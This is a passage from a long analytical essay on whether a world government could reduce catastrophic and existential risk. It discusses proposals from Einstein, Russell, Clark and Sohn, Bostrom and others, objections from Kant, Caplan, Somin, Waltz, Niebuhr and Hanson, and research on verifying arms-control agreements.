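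Einstein also acknowledged in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), an article for *The Atlantic* extracted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), that civil war would be possible because no member should be able to secede. Green's *Albert Einstein* (2003) records that he feared a world government might become a tyranny, but feared another war more.

Einstein later put more emphasis on persuasion. In 1948 he wrote to the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille that it would be better to show the Russians the advantages of joining than to compel them, according to History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*. In a message to a congress in Poland that year, he still argued that only a supranational organisation should have the authority to possess weapons of mass destruction, but the Poles left this out of the text they issued, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Einstein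 Questions Warsaw Report* (1948).

By 1950 he was arguing for a "restricted world government". In *Arms Can Bring No Security* (1950) he wrote that people cooperate peacefully mainly because they trust each other, and only secondarily because of courts and police. This is plausible, but it weakens the comparison with kings and barons, because a world government cannot be the main source of trust if trust has to come first.

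### Russell's conditions and Clark and Sohn's constitution

In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), Russell gave world government as one of four conditions for a society based on science to be stable. That government would need a monopoly of armed force. Prosperity would have to be widespread, so that no region had reason to envy another. Birth rates would have to be low everywhere, or growing populations would use up the gains. Finally, people would need room for individual initiative, with power spread as widely as the system allowed.

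These conditions support one another. A government that ruled over great inequality would face constant revolts, and might have to become very harsh to survive. Russell was describing a stable world, not predicting that people would soon create one. He expected great upheaval and suffering first, and for a few years after 1945 he had been willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war to bring about a world government.

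In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958, revised 1960), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn rewrote the UN Charter article by article to establish a world authority. It would have power only over matters directly related to preventing war, and states would keep all other powers.

Each country's votes in the General Assembly would depend on its population, up to a cap. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have 30 representatives, and the smallest countries would have one. National legislatures would choose the representatives at first, and voters would gradually take over choosing them. An executive council of 17 members would replace the Security Council, and no country would have a veto.

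Disarmament would take twelve years. For the first two, states would declare their weapons and inspectors would check the declarations. Over the next ten, every country would cut its forces, weapons and arms factories by a tenth of the original total each year, until it had only lightly armed police. A world police force would grow as national armies shrank. The 1960 version gave it between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time members and a larger reserve. No country could supply more than 3 per cent of either, so no national group could easily take over. A separate UN authority would hold some nuclear weapons, which the police could use only if someone else had used such weapons or was about to.

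The timetable addressed the dispute that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because neither superpower would have had to disarm first. But each year's cuts would make any hidden warheads matter more, which was Schelling's objection to disarmament. To solve this, Clark and Sohn proposed giving the world police enough power to deal with a state that cheated. The police would therefore need to be stronger than any state, including one that had kept a secret arsenal.

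### Bostrom's urn

All these plans were meant to stop wars between states. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a wider range of dangers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than careful policy.

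Bostrom imagines, for example, that Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government closed its physics departments, the dismissed students and professors would guess the reason. Foreign scientists would find the method themselves. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries through police raids and constant surveillance. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

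Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake. Third, people and governments have widely varying motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

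Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global economic output that lasts for over a decade. Such an event would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks a disaster of that size is bad enough to justify drastic measures. He also describes a version of the hypothesis limited to existential catastrophe, which is a stronger claim and needs stronger evidence.

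He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause a disaster | "Easy nukes": bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops attacks in advance |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive weapon | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first destroys the other side's nuclear forces | Global governance |
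| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20°C where scientists now expect about 3°C | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into an exotic form of matter | More caution, with limited effect |

Type 0 has some basis in history. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which correctly showed that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom points out that it was fortunate the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

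### Why he turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern states far more effectively. He thinks that restricting technology in general is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Restricting only the most dangerous research is sensible, as is developing protective technologies first, which he proposed in 2002. But this gains only time if defence remains much harder than attack.

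Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one such person, a thousand or a million. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere across a range of three to six orders of magnitude, halving the supply makes a difference in only about 5 to 10 per cent of cases. Changing motives would matter more in Type 2a, where a few governments make the decisions.

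Bostrom also considers narrower measures. Secrecy fails if others can make the same discovery. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. Caution by one laboratory or country does not restrain others. Each measure works against some dangers, but none against all four types. He concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance together would protect against most of them. Police would watch for individuals planning an attack, and a global institution would settle disputes between states and compel every state to police its own people. A single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone if one attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions.

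To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can then speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global economic output. He uses the example to illustrate what falling prices might make possible and does not recommend building the system.

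He warns against waiting until a black ball appears. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous method might spread online within hours of publication. Agreements between states take even longer, and decades of obvious danger have not persuaded governments to abolish nuclear weapons. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but a future government could then abuse it.

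Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He acknowledges that surveillance could help despots and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against the measures he describes, so people who cite him as an advocate of a world police state are mistaken. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball is one additional reason for stronger governance, and that how much it counts depends on how likely the hypothesis is.

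The argument also does not require a world government of the kind Einstein or Russell wanted. The global institution would have to prevent great-power wars and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave almost everything else to states. It would not have to be legitimate, since Bostrom notes that a dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would in theory be enough. No government is a reliable defence against Type 0, because Bostrom defines it as a mistake that well-coordinated decision-makers would also make.

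### Could narrower measures be enough?

Bostrom shows that each narrow measure would fail against some imaginable technology, but not that narrow measures will fail against the technologies people actually invent. Controls on plutonium and uranium would be useless if anyone could build a bomb from a battery, but nobody can, and the controls have worked fairly well. To justify worldwide surveillance, one also has to believe that easier methods of mass destruction are likely to exist.

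In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, and that most people who work on advanced technology seem to take it for granted, but he now has doubts. He estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

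Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry could make a spark that set the deserts alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until shortly before they could do it. The story shows that a long history without disaster is poor evidence of safety when the danger requires knowledge people have only just acquired. It is not evidence that Earth has a similar weakness, and Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

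Other parts of Nielsen's notes count against Bostrom's conclusion. How dangerous a technology is depends on its surroundings. Fire threatens a city less if it has fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a new virus threatens people less if their immune systems can fight it. A protective measure may therefore prevent an invention from becoming a black ball. Markets supply too little such protection because most of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it, so Nielsen suggests taxing companies for the risks they create and finding new ways to fund safety.

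Nielsen suspects there are alternatives to mass surveillance, but he does not say which he thinks most promising. He spends more time on whether surveillance could be made compatible with freedom. Existing surveillance systems have mostly had little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He finds this encouraging, because designers have hardly tried the obvious safeguards. Nobody has designed what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today.

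Bostrom's premise is strongest for a self-spreading pathogen that a small group could make with common equipment. He estimates that if five semi-skilled people could make such a pathogen in a year, and a single release could kill billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years without stronger controls. Even then, better vaccines and ventilation might reduce the harm enough to make worldwide surveillance unnecessary. For weapons that need rare materials or large factories, narrower measures have a good chance of working. Nobody knows which kind of weapon will come next, so people who disagree about the hypothesis are partly disagreeing about how much to give up as a precaution.

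### Tännsjö's global democracy

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues for a democratic world government. In *Global Democracy* (2008), he describes war, global injustice and environmental damage as collective action problems that sovereign states will not solve voluntarily. He concludes that the people who share these problems should decide together how to deal with them. All the people of the world would elect a parliament, which would choose a government with authority over every state.

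Tännsjö rejects the compromise that the political theorist David Held and others call cosmopolitan democracy, in which global institutions share power with sovereign states. He argues, much like the objection to Deudney's agency, that a world parliament could solve the problem only if it could overrule a great power, and that it would then already be a world government. The European Union is a partial counterexample, because its courts and members have disagreed for decades about who has final authority without the Union collapsing. But its members have never let it decide whether they go to war, which is the kind of question Tännsjö has in mind.

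A world electorate would make joining unattractive to some of the states whose membership matters most. China has about 17 per cent of the world's population and the United States about 4 per cent, so a parliament based strictly on population would give China four times as many seats. This is presumably why Clark and Sohn capped both at 30. Tännsjö has since become less confident that democracy can come first. In *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023), he considers a world government that begins as a despotism and becomes democratic later.

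### How political unity might reduce the risk of extinction

Tännsjö's case is about global problems in general, whereas Jebari and Adler (2025) concentrate on human extinction in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of disaster within a thousand years would be about 84 per cent. Jebari and Adler think a "world system of governance" could lower the risk in three ways.

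A world government would make war between great powers less likely. They argue that only such a war would use enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction, and that terrorist attacks or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, probably would not. Bostrom, by contrast, worries that future technology may give small groups the destructive power that only great powers have now.

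A world government would also reduce the rivalry that leads great powers to take risks in peacetime. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Governments that fear falling behind a rival tend to build first and worry about safety later. Jebari and Adler expect that the same pressure will make advanced AI more dangerous.

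Finally, a world government would make cooperation easier. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded tests and protective equipment, and some spread false claims about foreign vaccines. A global authority could tax or penalise states that did not do their share and compensate those that did. It could also be trusted with technologies that would be dangerous if individual states controlled them. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, and so might increase the danger unless trustworthy global institutions controlled the system. Governments would also need smaller armed forces. They spent $2.4 trillion on them in 2023, more than twice what the global surveillance Bostrom describes would cost, though they might not spend the savings on safety.

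The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would help so much. He reasons that the American government cares about roughly a twentieth of humanity and a world government would care about all of it, so the world government's incentive to prevent extinction would be only about 20 times as strong. He does not think this is enough to remove a very high risk. Jebari and Adler reply that he has overlooked unity's main effect, which is to change how states treat each other. Ending the security dilemma between two governments could lower the risk even if neither cared more about extinction.

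This is a good reply, but part of their case is true by definition. They define a world system of governance as a set of institutions that, among other things, significantly reduces the risk of war between states. Their definition covers everything from a centralised world state to a close union of sovereign states like the EU, and they treat these as about equally effective at reducing the risk of extinction. But a world state with the only army would remove most of the reasons for an arms race, while a union whose members kept their own armies might do so only as long as those members stayed on good terms.

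## The case against a world government

Critics of a world government fear what it might do with the world's only army. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they range from radicals and postcolonial thinkers to liberals and the far right. Some object because they value their own country's independence. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017), the American law professor Ilya Somin complains that the debate usually sets supporters of globalisation against nationalists. He dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders, but he opposes a world government because nobody could emigrate from it.

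### Tyranny with no way out

Immanuel Kant supported a world state in theory but rejected it in practice. In *Perpetual Peace* (Kant, 1795), he reasoned that states ought to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals do, and accept common laws until a single state included every nation. But states did not want this, so he settled for a "negative surrogate", a voluntary league that would try to prevent war without ruling its members. He admitted that the league would always be in danger of breaking down.

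Kant also feared a world state, warning that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, until a "soulless despotism" takes over and finally collapses into anarchy (quoted in Fang, *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, 2024). Some scholars, including Pauline Kleingeld, think he opposed only unification by conquest. Fang replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and did not think this made them despotic.

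On Fang's reading, Kant relied on public criticism to restrain rulers, and a world state would weaken that criticism in two ways. People would lose interest in decisions so remote from their lives. The rulers would also have no rivals, so they would have less need for a prosperous and educated population. Kant wrote that only the danger of war still moderated despotism, because a state needs wealth to be powerful, and people without freedom produce little wealth.

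The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument from twentieth-century history in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He looks at how totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life, have ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Caplan thinks Hitler would otherwise have ruled until he died. The Soviet Union and China changed after their dictators died. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese peasants farm for themselves again. Neither regime had been close to collapse. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and it softened because the next leaders would not accept so many deaths to maintain it.

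Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith in their system mainly because they could compare it with freer countries, where people were visibly richer and happier. Senior officials saw the most of the outside world. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind, and its neighbours might eventually be able to overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian state therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to the outside world and becoming weak.

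A totalitarian world state would not have to make this choice, because there would be no free country to envy, copy or fear. It could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan suggests stagnation would even help it survive, since a rule against all change is easier to apply than one against only those changes that might threaten the regime.

The rulers would still have to find loyal successors, and Caplan worries that technology will make this easier. The main weakness of the old regimes was that secret sceptics could rise through the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify such people before they were promoted, and drugs that extended life would make changes of leader rare. Caplan does not think better cameras would matter much, because the old regimes already controlled the public.

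Caplan admits that he has few cases, and that the fall of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly a single case. Stalin's and Mao's successors also had reasons for reform unrelated to foreign countries. Khrushchev and his colleagues had lived in fear of arrest under Stalin, and Mao had purged Deng twice. Officials in a world tyranny would have the same motive to make it milder. Caplan gives good reasons to think such a regime would outlast Stalin's, but not that it would stay a tyranny permanently, unless the technologies he describes work.

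In a later version of his essay, for the Cato Institute, Somin argues that moving abroad gives people more control over how they are governed than voting does. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people reasonably spend little time studying politics. A family that emigrates does choose its government, so it has good reason to learn about it first. Somin acknowledges that a world government might open the borders between its regions, but everyone would still live under the same central authority.

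Somin also points out that a small yearly risk of dictatorship adds up over a century, just as a small yearly risk of nuclear war does. He uses 1 per cent a year as an illustration but thinks the true figure could be higher, because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy.

### Whether a federal constitution would help

Supporters usually reply that a world government could be a democratic federation. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that he expects any world government to begin as a democracy, but worries about what it might become. The supporters' reply therefore depends on whether a constitution can keep power divided for a very long time.

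Somin cites three existing federations, the United States, Australia and Canada, as evidence that central governments tend to grow, especially in a crisis. The American federal government spent about 3 per cent of national output in 1929 and spends more than 20 per cent today. Australia's federal government took over income tax from the states in 1942 to pay for the war, and never gave it back. But Canada is a poor example, because its provinces have gained power since 1867, and the federal government has not used its right to disallow provincial laws since 1943.

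None of these three federations has become a dictatorship, which is the most important danger here. But a federal structure gave little protection in countries where a dictator did come to power. Hitler, for example, abolished Germany's state parliaments a year after he took office. Federalism seems to work where courts, voters and regional politicians are already determined to defend it, but it is much weaker against a leader who controls the police and the army. Other countries eventually removed Hitler, but under a world federation there would be no other countries to remove a dictator.

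Members could keep their own armed forces to deter a tyrannical world government. But those forces would also make it easier for members to resist a good world government that was trying to stop them from building a dangerous weapon.

### A world civil war

Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, argued that trying to create a world government could cause a war, and called the prospect of one "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he reasoned that states will not trust a central agency with their security unless it is strong enough to protect them from each other. The more powerful the states are, and the more they fear one another, the stronger the agency has to be. But a stronger agency is also more worth controlling. Rivals who had been competing for allies and territory would compete to control the agency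 instead, and the loser would have no army of its own to fall back on.

If the United States and China agreed to set up a world police force like the one Clark and Sohn proposed, each government would care more about who commanded it as their own armies shrank. If American officers held the top posts, Chinese leaders might fear that the force would be used against them, and hide some missiles or leave the agreement while they could still defend themselves. Americans would have the same fear if the commanders were Chinese. The danger would be greatest late in the transition, when neither country could defend itself against the new force but either might still be able to seize control of it.

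A constitution can make the centre harder to capture and less worth capturing. Clark and Sohn tried to do both by limiting police recruitment and the authority's powers. States have also united with little or no bloodshed. Australia's six colonies formed a federation in 1901 after their voters approved it in referendums. In Switzerland, a civil war in 1847 over how closely to unite the cantons killed only about a hundred people, and the federal constitution that followed still forms the basis of the Swiss state. But the Australian colonies shared a language and a monarch and had never been enemies, and the Swiss cantons had no weapons that could destroy each other's cities.

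Waltz's argument is most persuasive for rival great powers with little in common, which are also the states whose membership matters most. But critics should compare the risk of a world civil war with the risk of war under international anarchy. Waltz thought nuclear deterrence had made war between great powers very unlikely, so he saw little to gain from risking a civil war. Someone who expects deterrence to fail within a century or two could accept his reasoning about the transition to world government and still want to attempt it.

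### Whether a government can create a community

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy, doubted that a world government would have anything to govern. Niebuhr (1942) described a split between idealists, who wanted a single global government, and realists, who doubted that it was possible. He took the hope for unity seriously, and in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944) he called world community "mankind's final possibility and impossibility".

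Niebuhr's main argument, in "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1949), was that people cannot create a government simply by writing a constitution, and that a government has only a limited ability to create a community. He argued that most people obey the law because they share some idea of justice with their neighbours and feel they belong together. Police can deal with the few who disobey, but not with half the population. Supporters of world government often cited the American Constitution as a case of separate states choosing to unite. Niebuhr replied that it promised a "more perfect" union because Americans had already formed a union by fighting a common enemy.

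He expected the fear of nuclear war to be a poor substitute for such an enemy. He thought peoples had often united because they feared someone else, but never because they feared each other. The journalist Robert Wright is more hopeful. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Wright compares terrorism, epidemics and environmental damage to an invasion by hostile aliens, because together they threaten everyone. But countries often disagree about who is to blame for such threats and who should pay to stop them, which they would not do if aliens invaded.

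The best reply to Niebuhr is that states have often built nations. When Italy was unified in 1861, only a small minority of its people spoke Italian. French officials reported in 1863 that about a quarter of the population spoke no French. Schools, railways and military service gradually gave each country a common language and identity. More recently, Tanzania's government promoted Swahili after independence and taught children to think of themselves as Tanzanians, while politics in neighbouring Kenya remained more openly ethnic. In "Tribe or Nation?" (2004), the economist Edward Miguel compared a rural district in each country. Ethnically mixed areas raised much less money for their schools than uniform ones in the Kenyan district, but about as much in the Tanzanian one.

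These governments had advantages that a world government would lack. They could rule while building a nation, since none of their provinces had nuclear weapons, and they could present foreign countries as rivals. They also used a good deal of compulsion, as when French teachers punished children for speaking Breton. The method does not always work. Yugoslavia's communist government promoted "brotherhood and unity" for more than four decades, and the country then broke up in a series of wars.

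Niebuhr therefore has a strong case against founding a world government within a few years, as Einstein wanted in 1947, but a weaker one against institutions that grow over several generations. How much community a government needs also depends on what it does. People may accept common rules on uranium from a body they would never trust to tax them or educate their children. But if a powerful country broke those rules, citizens of other countries would have to be willing to risk their lives to enforce them.

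### Mistakes with no rival to correct them

A government can also do great harm without being oppressive. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, the economist Robin Hanson lists three fears about a world government: that it might decay, lead civilisation into suicide, or forbid people to settle other planets. In another essay, he compared a world government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if that mood is ever suicidal. To live 83 years, this person must get through about a thousand months without a suicidal mood. If one of many independent countries adopts a disastrous policy, the others can carry on, but a world government might impose that policy on everyone.

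The comparison is inexact because governments do not choose their policies at random each month, and a constitution can require large majorities and long delays before drastic changes. Separate governments are also less independent than the argument assumes, since a nuclear power that acted irrationally could already destroy much of the world along with itself. Hanson's point applies better to slow mistakes, such as a ban on a useful medicine, than to a nuclear war.

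Hanson does not think that existing forms of government could manage the whole world for long, and he finds this partly reassuring. He has spent decades developing "futarchy", a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, a world government might become possible, but its effects would depend on the goals people chose. A futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents content might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank to zero.

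The law professor Craig Lerner makes a broader case for division. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) starts from the biblical story in which people try to build a tower to heaven, and God confuses their languages and scatters them. Lerner takes this to suggest that humanity is better off divided. He argues that asteroids, diseases and weapons are too different for "global governance" to be the natural answer to all of them. Separate and even competing countries can try different responses, and voters know whom to blame when a response fails. He also thinks nation states are less likely to endanger humanity than a global ruler with modern technology and "a crusading faith to save Mankind".

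Jared Diamond gives a well-known example in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). In the fifteenth century, China's rulers ended the ocean voyages of the admiral Zheng He, and because China was politically united, their decision stopped such voyages everywhere in the country. Europe was divided, so Columbus could ask the rulers of Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. Competition helps new projects find support, including harmful ones. Diamond was explaining why Europeans spread across the world, and the peoples they conquered had little reason to welcome the result.

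A tyrannical world government would be especially likely to make mistakes. Caplan observes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, because a warning sounds like criticism. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan adds that such regimes can respond very effectively to a danger once they take it seriously, as Stalin's did with its atomic bomb project.

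Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues that giving a global government great power would probably increase existential risk. A state that could watch everyone would want to keep its power, which would not always require protecting the public. It could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even create them. Tabarrok also doubts that governments do what is best merely because they can. For example, economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, but most countries still have them because they benefit small groups with political influence.

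Tabarrok also expects tight control to delay vaccines and other protective inventions. He believes that many people working quickly and independently would have a better chance of finding them in time. But faster research helps only if governments and companies can also make and distribute the defences quickly. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a virus only once, so even if scientists discovered both on the same day, the virus could easily spread first.

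Hanson and Tabarrok were responding to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Hanson argued that people should look for new dangers in stronger governance as carefully as Bostrom had looked for new benefits. He worried that unlikely but extreme scenarios make a poor basis for policy, since critics can invent equally extreme opposing ones. He also said he had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more harm. That was a fair criticism of a claim about trends, but past trends would not reveal a new kind of weapon before somebody invented it.

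The main reply to these arguments is that competition between states also drives arms races. Rivalry led Spain to pay for Columbus's voyage, but it also led the Soviet Union to build a secret biological weapons programme. A federation might keep the useful kind of competition without the military kind. American states compete for businesses and residents, and copy each other's successful policies, without arming against one another. A federation like this would give Lerner and Somin much of what they want, provided the central government left its members real freedom to differ.

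A world federation would not satisfy Kant, who thought that rulers allowed freedom because they needed wealth to prepare for war. If he was right, removing the danger of war would also remove an important restraint on the world's rulers. In Somin's view, governments behave better partly because workers and investors can leave, and regions of a federation would still face that pressure. The central government would face neither that pressure nor the danger of war.

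### Objections that better design could meet

Some of these objections apply only to certain kinds of world government. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the homogeneity argument, a strong and pervasive world government would make the world's cultures too alike. This is a serious danger if the government runs schools and regulates speech, but much less so if it deals only with weapons. Voters could also follow a government with a few tasks more easily than one that managed the whole economy. Limits on each nation's votes and police recruits, like those Clark and Sohn proposed, would make it harder for one nation to dominate.

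Some objections to a world government would apply under any constitution, because they follow from having only one government. People would have no other country to flee to, no independent country as evidence that another way of life was possible, and no foreign army to overthrow a tyrant. Legal limits on the government's power would help only while its leaders obeyed the law. If they controlled the world's only major armed force, they could take over schools, courts and newspapers whether or not the constitution allowed it.

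Somin extends the warning to strong global institutions that are not formally a government. They could gradually become a world government in practice, and voters might pay less attention because nobody had announced one.

Supporters answer that critics notice the crimes of governments more readily than the harm done by having no government. Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that a world state need not lead to tyranny. A speaker in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* says that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than the absence of government did in Somalia. The comparison does not fit international anarchy very well, because people in separate states still have police and courts at home, which is why Hobbes thought anarchy among states was easier to bear.

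Somin doubts that a world government is needed. He argues that a few major powers can solve most global problems by agreement, because each knows that the agreement may collapse if it does not do its share. His best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a country that complied with the protocol did not risk invasion if another country cheated. With nuclear weapons, the major powers whose cooperation Somin relies on are also the ones that threaten each other.

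## Can inspectors tell peaceful work from weapons work?

Somin expects major powers to keep agreements because each fears that cheating would make the agreement collapse. A power has reason to fear this only if the others can detect its cheating. If inspectors can tell weapons work from peaceful work, governments can ban or limit the weapon and leave peaceful work alone. If inspectors cannot, governments must either control the technology itself, as supporters of science governance propose, or leave it unregulated.

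### Two obstacles to inspection

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments have controlled some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features matter. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. A battleship has armour and heavy guns that no cargo ship needs, but a vaccine factory and a germ-weapons factory may use the same fermentation tanks. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear reactor learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, while those at a drone factory might learn a good deal about its other drones and its trade secrets.

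| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible with spying or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft, tanks |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites, modern biology |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some of these changed over time, which gave them 29 cases. They judged the two features in each case, then examined whether governments reached an agreement, how they checked it and what had worried the negotiators. They rate 23 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

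In the most persuasive cases, the prospects for agreement changed when the technology did. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries then signed SALT I.

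Peaceful satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell from weapons. In 1967 American officials were confident that they could recognise a bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty did not need inspectors. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

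The ratings deserve some caution, because Vaynman and Volpe made the judgements themselves and found no case that counted against their theory. They rate motor vehicles as strong support, although governments had little wish to limit lorries anyway. They also give chemistry and modern biology the same scores, rating both as rare in armies, common in industry and hard to sort into peaceful and military work, yet they place only biology in the dead zone. The scores therefore cannot explain why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not.

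Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating should not by itself prevent agreements, since a government can remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere. But this access can endanger the country that allows it, because the inspectors may also learn how to attack that country.

In their mathematical model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, cheating does not pay if

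[p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that monitoring catches a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that a cheat would lose, G is the gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. Suppose p is 10 per cent, S is 4, G is 30 and k is 1. Then m must be at least 44 per cent, or 72 per cent if G is 40. A ban on all nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, which fits Schelling's objection to disarmament.

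In the model, access also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If that limit were 60 per cent in this example, the two states could agree in the first case but not in the second.

Coe and Vaynman compared the model with the historical record in three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree on limits on aircraft or armies. France wanted inspections, but British ministers feared that inspectors would discover "the bareness of the cupboard" and that France would stop relying on British protection.

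In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The CIA had placed agents in the UN inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Saddam obstructed inspectors mainly at his palaces and security offices. American officials took this as proof that he still had weapons, although he had suspended the programmes by 1996.

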